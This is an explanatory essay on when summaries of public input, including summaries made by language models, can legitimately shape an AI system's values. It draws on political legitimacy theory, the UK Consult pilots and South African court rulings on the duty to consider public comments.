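# When AI-aggregated public input is a legitimate source of values for AI systems

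## What it means to ask the public for an AI system's values

In AI, value elicitation means finding out what people think an AI system should do or refuse to do, so that their answers can shape it. AI developers and governments both collect opinions this way, and both have begun to summarize the replies with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether the result can justify what a developer then builds is partly a technical question about whether the summary matches what people wrote. It is also partly an old question in political theory about when people have good reason to accept a decision that someone else made for them.

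### Why a developer has to choose

A raw language model imitates text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, which gives it values whether or not anyone writes them down. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind the annotators prefer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that this aligns the model with the preferences of that particular group of annotators.

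The alternative is to write the values down. A model constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or guide an AI model. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method. The model learns from answers revised against excerpts of the document, and in a later stage, feedback based on the document replaces human ratings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses such a document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a counterpart called the Model Spec.

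OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a clever enough model can work out the right answer by itself in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". The company gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should provide the plan, and insisting that the user first justify the venture morally is a violation. Many thoughtful people would want the opposite. Somebody at OpenAI had to choose between these views, because no amount of reasoning ability settles which one the model should follow.

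At present, AI companies choose most of the values themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, and outside developers and users direct the model within them. Critics object to this arrangement even where they might like the values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published online by the California Law Review, argues that Anthropic's constitution leaves Anthropic to decide, and that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

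OpenAI gave much the same reason for turning to the public when it asked about a thousand people how its models should behave. "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave", it wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025). Beltoft and colleagues add a national reason. Writing about publicly backed models, with Denmark as their example, they argue that a country that writes no AI constitution of its own will inherit norms from companies whose products fit no particular country's laws or democratic traditions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the public can read and dispute a list of written principles far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment went further by training a model on principles drawn from public input.

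A company survey would not necessarily satisfy the critics. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that legislatures and treaties should settle the most serious uses of AI, such as choosing bombing targets. A consultation that the company designs and interprets still leaves the company in control.

### Four ways of asking

"Public input" covers at least four different things, and they yield different evidence.

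An open call for comments lets anyone answer in their own words. It reaches many people cheaply and turns up cases nobody thought to ask about. But contributors select themselves, and they tend to broadcast their views without engaging with anyone else's. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, observe this in comment periods on proposed regulations, where agencies then struggle to find useful comments in a mass of often duplicate text.

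An opinion poll puts fixed questions to a sample that the pollster chose to resemble some population, so its results can represent people who would never have written in. But a poll cannot supply information that the respondents lack. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) describes how survey after survey in American anti-poverty programmes "documented" that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and assumed that a small request stood the best chance. Arnstein suggests that playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the women had known that free health insurance was possible.

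Voting on statements falls between the two. On platforms such as Pol.is, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software groups people who vote alike. The results show where the groups agree and disagree. This method records participants' positions well but captures little of their reasoning.

Another method is discussion among a selected sample. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members receive a briefing and discuss the issue in small groups. A citizens' assembly works similarly and ends with recommendations. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that people in such forums learn facts, change their minds and become more willing to accept outcomes they did not want. In their view, this change of preferences distinguishes deliberation from merely adding preferences up. But a citizens' assembly typically has only 50 to 200 members,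 and even a well-funded deliberative poll reaches only a few hundred people.

Real exercises mix these types. OpenAI's was closest to a poll, but it also collected free text. For each prompt in a series, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

### Ten thousand comments on medical questions

All four need aggregation, which turns many individual contributions into one result, such as a summary, a ranking or a set of principles. Beth Simone Noveck's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) treats machine summaries of public input as a form of compression, and argues that every act of compression determines what stays visible to an institution and what disappears.

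Suppose a company wants a rule for how its chatbot should answer medical questions. It posts a form in its app for a month and receives 10,000 comments. A language model sorts the comments under a list of themes and counts each theme, a process researchers call thematic coding. It then writes a two-page summary, which a product team reads before setting the rule.

Whoever consults the public chooses the question, and its wording affects the answers. Asking "How should our chatbot answer medical questions?" assumes that it should answer them, and the same people would give more cautious replies to "When should our chatbot refuse a medical question?" OpenAI made a similar choice when it showed participants prompts that its staff had selected instead of asking them to review the whole Spec, and the company concedes that the selection shaped the feedback.

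Whoever runs the exercise also chooses the participants, perhaps without noticing. A form inside an English-language app reaches people who already use the app and read English. It misses people such as a patient who tried the chatbot once, got bad advice and deleted it. OpenAI recruited people living in 19 countries, which is broad for a first attempt, but about a third lived in the United States and all had to read English.

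The summary is where the choices get harder to see. Say the 10,000 comments divide like this:

- 5,500 want a plain answer followed by advice to see a doctor
- 2,500 want the chatbot to say nothing beyond "see a doctor"
- 1,400 want a plain answer without that advice, many of them because they have no doctor to see
- 600 are about something else.

A summary could open with "69% of contributors want plain answers to medical questions" (5,500 + 1,400 = 6,900) or with "80% want the chatbot to send people to a doctor" (5,500 + 2,500 = 8,000). Both statements are accurate, but the first favours a permissive rule and the second a cautious one. Both also leave out the people without a doctor, whose reason may be the most useful part of the input.

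Checking a summary for false statements is therefore not enough. It should also be judged on what is usually called fidelity, which is how accurately and completely it reports what contributors said, including minority views. Noveck asks for fidelity and for traceability, the ability to follow a sentence in the summary back to the comments it is based on. She also wants the summary to preserve disagreement, contributors to be able to contest it, and a clear connection between what an institution hears and what it decides.

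OpenAI's experience shows how much the method of summarising can matter. The company tried two ways of turning participants' rankings and explanations into proposed changes. A researcher read the material and drafted proposals, and a model separately identified disagreements and drafted its own. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want AI models to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this inference, but it can scale with the number of participants, which a researcher cannot do. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals from either method reflected what they meant.

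Finally, a decider with the power to act on the input, here the product team, weighs the summary against legal risk, cost and other concerns. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company also said that a change was less likely to succeed the higher it reached in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, so participants had the least influence over the firmest rules.

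A better-designed consultation would make these four choices differently, but it would still have to make them. Whoever designs a participatory procedure makes value judgements before any participant has authorised them. Beltoft and colleagues, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, call this a bootstrapping problem.

### Accepted, or justified?

Suppose the company now surveys its users and finds that most think it settled the medical rule fairly. Does this finding show that the rule is legitimate?

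Whether public input is a legitimate source of values for an AI system depends on what "legitimate" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive from a normative concept. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe in it, which a survey can measure. In the normative sense, legitimacy is a standard that even a popular authority can fail to meet. For John Rawls, the standard concerns whether the use of coercive power is justified. For Joseph Raz, it concerns whether people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by relying on their own judgement.

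The company's survey establishes only descriptive legitimacy. Its users may approve because they mistakenly believe that a person read every comment. People can also distrust a careful process that deserves their trust.

David Beetham connected the two concepts by arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. If the chatbot's users think people without a doctor deserve a hearing, but the summary left those people out, the process fails by the users' own standards even if they approve of it. This seems the most useful version of legitimacy for AI consultations, because an outsider can check whether the process meets those standards.

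The question here is whether a summary of public input can justify an AI system's values, so a decision counts as legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as rightly made, even when they disagree with it. Political theory applies only loosely, because Rawls and Raz wrote about states. A chatbot company can't imprison people, and a dissatisfied user can try a competitor. But few users change a model's defaults or know what they are, so a company that sets them for millions of people still has to justify them.

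### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union make finer distinctions. Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input, which depends on participation by the people, and output, which depends on how well the resulting policies work for them. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput, the quality of the process between the two. Throughput depends on whether the process is competent and open to the people it affects, and whether citizens can see how it works and hold someone accountable for it.

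In the medical case, input legitimacy depends on who wrote the 10,000 comments and who was unable to comment. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the company turned the comments into the rule, including whether a contributor could find out what the language model did with a particular comment. Output legitimacy depends on whether the finished rule serves people with medical questions.

Schmidt argues that input and output can sometimes make up for each other, so people may forgive thin participation if the policy works. Good throughput, meaning a good process, will not persuade the public to overlook a bad policy or minimal participation. But an incompetent or biased process discredits even wide participation and effective policy. Schmidt kept to that position in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), calling throughput indispensable but no substitute for the other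 two.

Part of Schmidt's argument concerns public perceptions, and so legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it also applies fairly well to justification. Machine summarising is part of throughput. If Schmidt is right, a slanted summary can undermine a consultation that reached everyone, but even a perfect summary gains the company little legitimacy if it consulted the wrong people.

### Arnstein's ladder

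Arnstein's article on urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes in American cities ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have to determine the end product. The ranking is a ladder of eight rungs, grouped into three bands.

| Band | Rungs, from the bottom up | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy | Receive persuasion or "treatment" from officials |
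| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear, speak and advise; officials keep the right to decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate as partners, hold most of the seats, or run the programme |

The 10,000 comments belong on the fourth rung, consultation. Arnstein thought that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step towards full participation but is a sham on its own, because nothing assures citizens that anyone will act on what they say. If the company invited a dozen commenters onto an advisory panel, it would climb one rung, to placation. Partnership requires much more. In Philadelphia, residents won five of the eleven seats on a policy committee, along with the power to keep any plan from the city council until officials had negotiated with them over their objections. Arnstein expected such demands to reach "big business" next.

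Beltoft and colleagues apply Arnstein's ladder to AI constitutions and place open public input, including their own proposal for citizen contributions, largely at the level of tokenism. They argue that such input can reveal where a model's stated values conflict with people's experience of the model, but cannot resolve a moral conflict or draft the constitution. For those tasks, they want a deliberative body with real authority. They are less critical of the lower rungs than Arnstein is, and hold that asking for input without any obligation to act on it is not illegitimate in itself, provided that the designers state which rung they are on.

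Moving up Arnstein's ladder of participation gives citizens more power, which can let in harmful values if many of them act in bad faith. In a computer simulation, 1,000 citizens proposed provisions for a constitution and a committee of 50 developers and citizens voted on them. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were acting in bad faith and developers held a quarter of the committee's seats, the median run produced a document made up entirely of harmful provisions. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, almost nothing harmful got through. The simulation's assumption that developers never act in bad faith largely explains this result, and Arnstein would hardly have accepted that assumption about the people in charge.

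Arnstein acknowledged some of the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and a ladder that matched the real world might have 150 rungs. The ladder also doesn't show whether the citizens at the top represent anyone else, whether they decide well, or how much power is enough. Meaningful participation, which is participation with a real chance of influencing the decision, requires less power than partnership but more than the chance to submit comments that nobody reads. The law often aims for this middle ground with a duty to consider, which obliges decision-makers to give public input proper attention without requiring them to follow it.

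There are five competing views about what would be enough to justify an AI system's values. Some people want machines to read every comment. Courts have developed a second view, that input must be able to influence the decision. Deliberative democrats want a representative sample of the public to weigh the issues first. Others would let machines draft as long as people judge the draft, and a fifth group would keep language models out of formal decisions altogether. These groups disagree about whether summaries are faithful, whose opinions they represent, and whether the input changes anything.

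## The case for letting machines read every comment

Supporters of machine reading argue that often no person would read every comment carefully anyway. New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill, which would have redefined the principles of the country's founding treaty with Māori, drew more than 300,000 public submissions. David Wilson, who oversees Parliament's procedures as Clerk of the House, said that this was more than the last two parliaments had received in total and that no individual MP could read them all (RNZ, *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions*, 2025).

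Governments cope with such numbers by taking longer or reading less. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) puts manual coding of free-text answers at over half of a typical consultation's budget, and the work can take months. The department advises its researchers to draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. In larger consultations, analysts sometimes code only a sample, so some comments never enter the analysis.

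Human readers also make procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has built a tool called Consult to sort replies to government consultations. DSIT's public record of the tool, *Consult*, describes an early test in which people made such mistakes on 29 of 1,200 responses.

Machine reading at least gets every comment into the analysis, and faster reading could widen participation in other ways. DSIT thinks departments might run more consultations. Xinyu Fu, a planning researcher who ran a pilot with Hamilton City Council in New Zealand, told RNZ that developers send many of the submissions on local plans. Planners could spend the hours they save with communities that seldom write in, including Māori. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* gives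 examples of tools that help people who struggle to write in the official language. The Swiss city of Lugano used software to collect and transcribe about 2,500 spoken statements on self-driving vehicles. Machine translation let people contribute to the Conference on the Future of Europe in any of 24 languages.

Noveck, writing for Reboot Democracy, thinks that as listening to the public becomes easier for governments, the bottleneck is becoming training. Most public servants have never been systematically taught whom to involve or how to connect what they hear to a decision.

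### How a machine sorts 10,000 comments

Take again the company with 10,000 comments on how its chatbot should answer medical questions. Thematic coding would go roughly as follows.

Staff first put the comments into one format and remove personal details. They also have to decide how to handle duplicates. If 970 people send the same template letter, staff can keep one copy and note the number, or count it 970 times. Independent Water Commission (2025), the summary of responses to a review of the water industry in England and Wales, reports a template campaign of that size in a separate section. Whether copies should add weight is a separate dispute.

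Next, a language model proposes themes. Consult gives the model the question with some background, because a consultation question can be hard to interpret alone. The model labels each comment as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, extracts themes from batches of comments with the same label, merges similar themes, and rewords them neutrally. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The Department for Transport's tool runs a model on the same comments several times, shuffling their order, since a comment's position in a long text can affect how well a model handles it. The tool also searches for what the department calls golden insights, which are themes that only a few people raise but that matter for policy.

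People then edit the list of themes. Scottish officials, for example, split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each characteristic (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). At the Department for Transport, reviewers also read a random sample of comments to look for missed themes, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses. They use a statistical model to estimate how many comments they must read to be about 95% confident that no main theme is missing. Reviewers can delete themes they consider unimportant for policy, so an official may remove an issue before anyone counts how many people raised it.

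Once the list of themes is settled, the model goes through the comments one at a time and marks every theme that applies, if any. The Department for Transport runs this step several times and keeps a theme for a comment only if most runs marked it. Software then counts the themes. The department tells its staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt", because contributors select themselves and coders make mistakes.

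Officials who use Consult write the final report themselves, with the counts and the original comments to refer to. Other officials use AI to help with drafting. Nelson City Council in New Zealand used an AI summary in the first draft of its report to councillors, then revised the draft many times. In Cambridge, England, the council used a tool that generated a full report on a design consultation, and staff estimated that it halved their analysis time, according to the OECD.

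The last step is checking, and the usual measure is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the machine's labels that a human reviewer accepts, with recall, the share of the reviewer's labels that the machine found:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall)

Suppose someone tells the chatbot company, "Just give me the answer, I can't get an appointment." The reviewer marks two themes, "plain answers" and "no access to a doctor", and the model marks only the first. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.67. Evaluators average this score over all the comments. The model would get the same score if it had missed "plain answers" instead, even though thousands of other people made that point and the company could hardly overlook it.

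### The British pilots

The UK government's interest in Consult is largely financial. Its *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* estimates that officials spend about 75,000 days a year analysing consultations, at a staff cost of £20 million. In DSIT's early test, Consult took three minutes to analyse a sample that took people six hours, at a four-hundredth of the cost. It matched a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for two human advisers.

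Consult's first live trial was on a Scottish consultation about procedures such as lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six officials checked the themes Consult had assigned to every response, taking a median of 23 seconds each, and changed nothing 60% of the time. The average F1 score was 0.76.

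When the officials made changes, they mostly added themes (1,671 additions and 763 removals). They marked 793 responses as containing something outside the agreed list, while Consult marked only 47. Looking back, they thought Consult's longer first list had covered most of these points, and that they should have changed its themes less. They also found approving the themes exhausting, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not scale.

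Makinson and colleagues call the effect on the ranking of themes negligible, and they consider the ranking more important for policy than exact counts. "Negligible" seems a little generous. On the question they use as an illustration, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After officials corrected the results, B was first with 329 and A had 250. No theme moved more than one place, but a minister who asked for the most common view would have got a different answer.

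The Independent Water Commission's call for evidence was much larger, with 50,114 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. But according to the Commission, only 1,605 responses came through the official website, and about 96% came from four campaigns. Two of those campaigns did not follow the official questions, so the Commission considered them separately. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities had sent in their own formats, so the organisations with the most resources could be sure of a human reader when most members of the public could not.

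A third trial used Pathways to Work, a consultation on disability benefits. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the DSIT team that builds Consult, covers 87,738 answers and 125 reviewers. Reviewers corrected Consult about equally often whether or not the respondent reported a disability (27.0% and 27.6% of answers).

| Consultation | Size | Consult's themes unchanged | F1, Consult and reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
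|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 2,207 responses | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 50,114 responses (reviewers checked a sample) | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Pathways to Work | 87,738 answers reviewed | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The government says Consult is at least as accurate as people, meaning that the scores in the last two rows are higher between Consult and a reviewer than between two reviewers. There are reasons to be cautious about that comparison.

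The government's headline figure from the water trial was that Consult agreed with one or both groups of reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The 64–69% in the Incubator for AI's *Insights* is a fairer comparison with the 55%. Consult still comes out ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

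Another problem is that reviewers in the Scottish and Pathways to Work trials saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and accepting an answer is easier than changing it. When the Department for Transport tested its own tool, F1 was 0.75 when people had coded the comments independently and 0.93 when they corrected the tool's work. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring on the machine's answer may not explain the whole gap, but I expect it explains some of it.

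In Pathways to Work, the two scores also come from different stages. Pairs of reviewers coded a first set of answers, policy experts commented on the themes, and single reviewers then checked Consult on a second set. Clearer themes could have raised the later score. A smaller test scored Consult and two reviewers on the same answers from a campaign website, so their scores can be compared directly. Consult's F1 scores against the reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. On this evidence, Consult assigns themes about as consistently as officials do, though neither is very consistent on some material.

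The UK government said in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response, but it has moved more slowly than that. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests on a small number of live consultations, and the government's *Consult* (2026) announces a waiting list and a full roll-out in 2027.

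The Incubator and the innovation charity Nesta held 18 sessions with 144 members of the public, who strongly supported Consult and welcomed its built-in human oversight. That support may not carry over to a version with fewer human checks. It also establishes only descriptive legitimacy, meaning that people accept the tool, whether or not its use is justified.

### New Zealand, and the reply that people can do it

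In New Zealand, each parliamentary committee decides for itself whether to use AI on the submissions it receives, without central guidelines. Wilson told RNZ that the Office of the Clerk, which first screens submissions for relevance and defamation, does not use AI for this work and is "not rushing into it". Wilson can imagine software flagging irrelevant or defamatory submissions, but would not trust it to make judgements.

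When the Ministry for Regulation consulted on its proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, it received 22,821 submissions. A language model sorted the emails and online forms by whether they supported the bill, partly supported it, opposed it or took no clear position. Ministry staff read a sample of 939, about 4% of the total, to identify themes and views on specific proposals, and looked at another 605 separately. A senior official defended the method by saying that many submissions made similar points. Nelson's council received 1,505 submissions, and its staff and elected members read every one, using AI alongside their own reading.

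Eddie Clark, who teaches public law at Victoria University of Wellington, argues that people can read submissions even when there are very many of them. In 2021, before AI tools for this were widely available, a bill to ban conversion practices drew more than 100,000 submissions, and staff read and processed them. He thinks governments now deny staff the time and resources to do this. He also faults the timing of the ministry's consultation on the Regulatory Standards Bill. It ran from mid-November to mid-January, mostly over the holidays, which encouraged people to save their objections for the committee stage and send them all at once.

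Some arithmetic supports Clark. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per answer, checking a machine's labels on 100,000 answers would take about 640 hours, or a little under two weeks for ten people. The real figure would be higher, because long answers pull the average above the median and many submissions to Parliament are longer than a survey answer. Even so, the work is possible with enough budget. At the same rate, checking the chatbot company's 10,000 comments would take about 64 hours, which a company able to build a chatbot can afford.

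Clark's argument weakens the claim that skimming is the only alternative to unsupervised machine reading. But it does not show that the machine is useless. Scottish officials said it saved them a lot of time even though they checked everything.

### Whether anyone expects to be heard

The OECD collected 50 cases of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries and sorted them into nine types of use, including translation, moderation of online debate and analysis of comments. It found the cases through desk research, so they show what governments are trying rather than how common or successful these uses are. In France, officials used AI to group contributions to the 2019 national debate, which drew 1.9 million submissions through its website. An experiment on Madrid's participation platform grouped people with similar interests and summarised comments on their proposals. Participants felt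 less overwhelmed, but the summaries needed more work.

The most awkward finding for supporters, from the same review, is that many people don't expect their government to act on public input. In the OECD's 2023 Trust Survey, slightly more than a third of people thought their government would change a policy because most of the public opposed it, and fewer than a third thought it would adopt views expressed in a public consultation. Both figures had fallen since 2021. The OECD concludes that AI cannot repair the missing connection between consultations and decisions, which it attributes partly to a lack of political will. If people don't comment because they expect officials to ignore them, they have little reason to start just because AI can read comments faster.

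### The standards supporters set themselves

Careful supporters accept much of this, and Noveck's five standards require more than speed. *AI in Public Consultation*, from the Consultation Institute, a British body that advises on consultations, recommends similar standards and says authorities should also declare where they used AI and how they checked it. Current tools meet some of these standards better than others.

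Fidelity has been tested the most, but the pilots measure agreement with officials, and nobody running them asked contributors whether the themes captured what they meant. What summaries leave out needs separate study.

Disagreement is hard to preserve. Consult's neutral themes group people on opposite sides under the same heading, so a report has to show the positions people took on each theme. In Scotland, some reviewers used the "other" label because they had nowhere to record a negative view. The Consultation Institute wants authorities to address minority views directly instead of leaving them in an appendix. The Department for Transport's search for rare themes helps preserve them, as long as officials don't delete those themes during editing.

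The tools offer fairly good traceability for officials, who can open the original comments behind a theme. At the Department for Transport, they can also read the model's explanation for proposing the theme. A contributor who wants to know what happened to a particular comment would need the same access.

The right to contest is the weakest point. According to DSIT's record, Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and complaints go to whichever department ran the consultation. Officials can correct the machine's labels, but commenters cannot. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a better model for meetings, a Dutch tool called Dembrane that transcribes small-group discussions and produces an analysis while participants are still in the room to challenge it. An online consultation could do something similar by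 publishing a draft summary and inviting corrections before anyone makes a decision.

Software cannot supply the link between public input and a decision. The Consultation Institute wants authorities to explain how the input shaped the outcome, or why it did not, and asks what kind of audit would convince a court that an authority had properly considered the responses. DSIT lists the same legal concern among Consult's risks and says it is still working on it with government lawyers.

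## The courts' view that input must be able to influence the decision

Officials condensed public comments for decision-makers long before language models existed, and people who felt ignored went to court. Judges have therefore already dealt with the question of when an authority that relied on someone else's sorting has properly considered what the public told it, which DSIT is now discussing with government lawyers. South Africa's Constitutional Court applies the duty to consider public input to Parliament itself, and strikes down Acts that Parliament passed in breach of it. In late 2026 it decided two such disputes ten weeks apart, with opposite results.

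### South Africa's duty to involve the public

South Africa's Constitution requires both houses of Parliament and the nine provincial legislatures to "facilitate public involvement" in making laws. The lower house is the National Assembly. In the upper house, the National Council of Provinces (NCOP), each province has one vote on bills that affect the provinces, and the provincial legislature tells its delegates how to vote through an instruction called a mandate. A resident's comment may have to pass through a local hearing, a provincial report, a mandate and a national committee before anyone votes, and it can be lost at any step.

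The leading case is *Doctors for Life International v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2006). An organisation of doctors challenged several health laws because the National Council of Provinces (NCOP) had left public hearings to the provinces, most of which had too little time to hold any. The court struck down the laws on abortion and traditional healers, and gave Parliament 18 months to pass them again properly. It upheld a law on dental technicians that had drawn hardly any public interest.

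The standard is reasonableness. As the Constitutional Court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026) restates it, people must have a reasonable opportunity to learn about the issues and to have an adequate say, and the opportunity must be "capable of having influenced the decision taken". How much this requires depends on the importance of the law, on time and expense, and on what Parliament itself has said it will do. The more a law affects people, the more participation Parliament owes them, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *When the public is left out, the law falls short*. (The centre's lawyers represented one of the challengers in the first of the 2026 cases.)

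Parliament does not have to do what the comments ask. In *Merafong Demarcation Forum v President* (2008), residents of a municipality west of Johannesburg opposed its transfer from Gauteng province to North West. Gauteng's legislature heard them and at first supported them, but then voted for the transfer without consulting them again. A majority of the court upheld the transfer.

The duty stops there because South Africa combines representative and participatory democracy. Voters choose a parliament to make laws and can vote it out, whereas people who come to a hearing speak for themselves. Parliament must consider their comments, or the duty would add nothing to the right to vote, but it need not follow them, since that would let whoever turned up overrule the electorate.

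In *Mogale and Others v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2023), the Constitutional Court said that public participation is meant to protect marginalised people whose interests a legislature might otherwise ignore or misrepresent. The court linked the importance of participation to the colonial and apartheid governments' complete disregard for the views of the people they ruled. The judgment quotes Nelson Mandela's memory of village meetings where everyone who wanted to speak did so, whether chief or subject.

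The law in *Mogale* concerned traditional leaders, whose powers affect millions of people in rural areas. Monitors sent by activists to the public hearings wrote down what went wrong. Parliament complained that the activists had sued so late that it no longer had its own records of the hearings. The court rejected that argument because nobody could have sued before the President signed the bill, and the activists sued about two years later. The court declared the law invalid but suspended the order for 24 months so that Parliament could replace it.

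*Mogale* also repeats a limit from *Doctors for Life*. The court will normally hear a complaint about participation only from someone who tried to take part and then sued as soon as practicable, which excludes opponents who showed no interest in public hearings until they lost the vote.

### The Public Procurement Act

On 17 September 2026 the court unanimously struck down an Act on how the state buys goods and services. The Act was meant to replace rules scattered across at least 34 pieces of legislation. The problem arose from its fourth chapter, on preferences for bidders from groups disadvantaged by past discrimination.

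The National Assembly's finance committee invited comments in August 2023. About 112 stakeholders sent more than 2,200 lines of commentary, and 31 individuals and organisations spoke at two days of online hearings. The National Treasury then prepared the official response for the committee. On 17 November it gave the committee a presentation, a report, a spreadsheet of comments, and an entirely new set of provisions on preferences.

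Treasury had drafted responses to only 25 of the 112 submissions, and blamed a lack of time. A week later it said it had dealt with 16 more, for a total of 41, but admitted that its team had been unable to review every comment. The committee adopted the bill anyway on 1 December, and the full Assembly passed it five days later.

The new chapter was a different proposal from the one people had commented on. The original let public bodies design their own preference policies, while the replacement prescribed those policies in detail, shut some categories of bidders out of some contracts, and added targets for groups such as military veterans. Parliament argued that the first version had "foreshadowed" these changes, although its counsel conceded at the hearing that the change was material. The Constitutional Court held that a material change requires a new chance to comment. Stakeholders at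 the November meeting had received the text four hours beforehand, and each had two minutes to respond. The NCOP invited comments on it early in 2024, but the court held that the Assembly had to give the public a separate opportunity to comment.

Committee members had the spreadsheet of comments and could in theory have read all of it, but the court found no evidence that they had read or discussed the more than 1,000 rows to which Treasury had not responded. They relied on Treasury's presentations and summaries, which largely excluded those rows. The court called this a "downstream preclusion effect", meaning that once Treasury had left a comment out, lawmakers had no chance to be persuaded by it.

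A legislature can still rely on a summary. The court required Parliament to properly consider "a significant number" of submissions, not all of them. It also noted that nobody had produced evidence that Treasury had dealt with the comments by theme, and that nobody could tell whether its answers to some comments covered the rest. Both remarks suggest that a good thematic summary might have changed the outcome of this part of the case.

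With a tool like Consult, Treasury could have sorted the 2,200 lines quickly and could hardly have blamed a lack of time. But the court also inferred that Treasury had probably been preparing the new chapter well before it finished with the comments, and that the comments it did read therefore had no effect on the chapter. Faster sorting would not have made Treasury wait for the comments before preparing the chapter, or given stakeholders more than four hours.

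The notice periods were also a problem because both houses invited people about three weeks before a hearing, while Parliament's own guidance recommends at least five. The court did not treat the guidance as strictly binding, but it held that a legislature must explain why it departs from its own standards, and Parliament offered no explanation.

### How Parliament processed 339,000 submissions

The other case concerned National Health Insurance (NHI), a plan for a state fund that would buy healthcare for everyone registered with it. The Portfolio Committee on Health (2023), the Assembly committee in charge of the bill, counted 338,891 written submissions. It also held hearings in all nine provinces, with 11,564 people attending and 961 speaking.

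Parliament was badly unprepared for this volume. Nine months after the deadline, staff had processed 3% of about 34,000 hand-delivered submissions and had apparently not begun on a similar number of emails, according to Medical Brief's *MPs debate problem of tens of thousands of NHI Bill submissions*, a digest of press reports from 2020. MPs considered hiring an outside contractor. Siviwe Gwarube, an opposition MP, wanted clear limits on the contractor's role and said her party would refuse "if they encroach on what we are meant to do", much the same worry that people now raise about software.

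In the end Parliament recruited about 20 staff to analyse the submissions by hand. The committee's chair, Kenneth Jacobs, described their method in Spotlight's *Where we are in the NHI legislative process and what happens next* (2022). They logged and categorised the submissions of about a page, then analysed them by theme in a report. They read submissions of two to 200 pages separately and more closely, recording who had sent each one and what it recommended for each clause. At least 283,009 of the total were "accompanying submissions", including petitions in support of other submissions, so at most about 56,000 stood on their own.

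The order of events raises doubt about whether the written comments could influence the bill, but it does not prove that they came too late. The committee went through the bill clause by clause between June and 16 November 2022, and took up its consolidated table of public submissions only on 22 November. But members had already heard oral evidence and received the health department's response to the hearings, and they went on discussing amendments into 2023.

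The submissions also show why a duty to obey public input would have been unworkable. By Jacobs's count, 85% of those who spoke at the provincial hearings supported the bill. Most of the hand-delivered submissions reportedly supported it too, while most of the emails opposed it, though Medical Brief points out that it is unclear how anyone knew this when so few submissions had been processed. Parliament could not have obeyed all of these groups, and the totals mostly reflect who used which channel.

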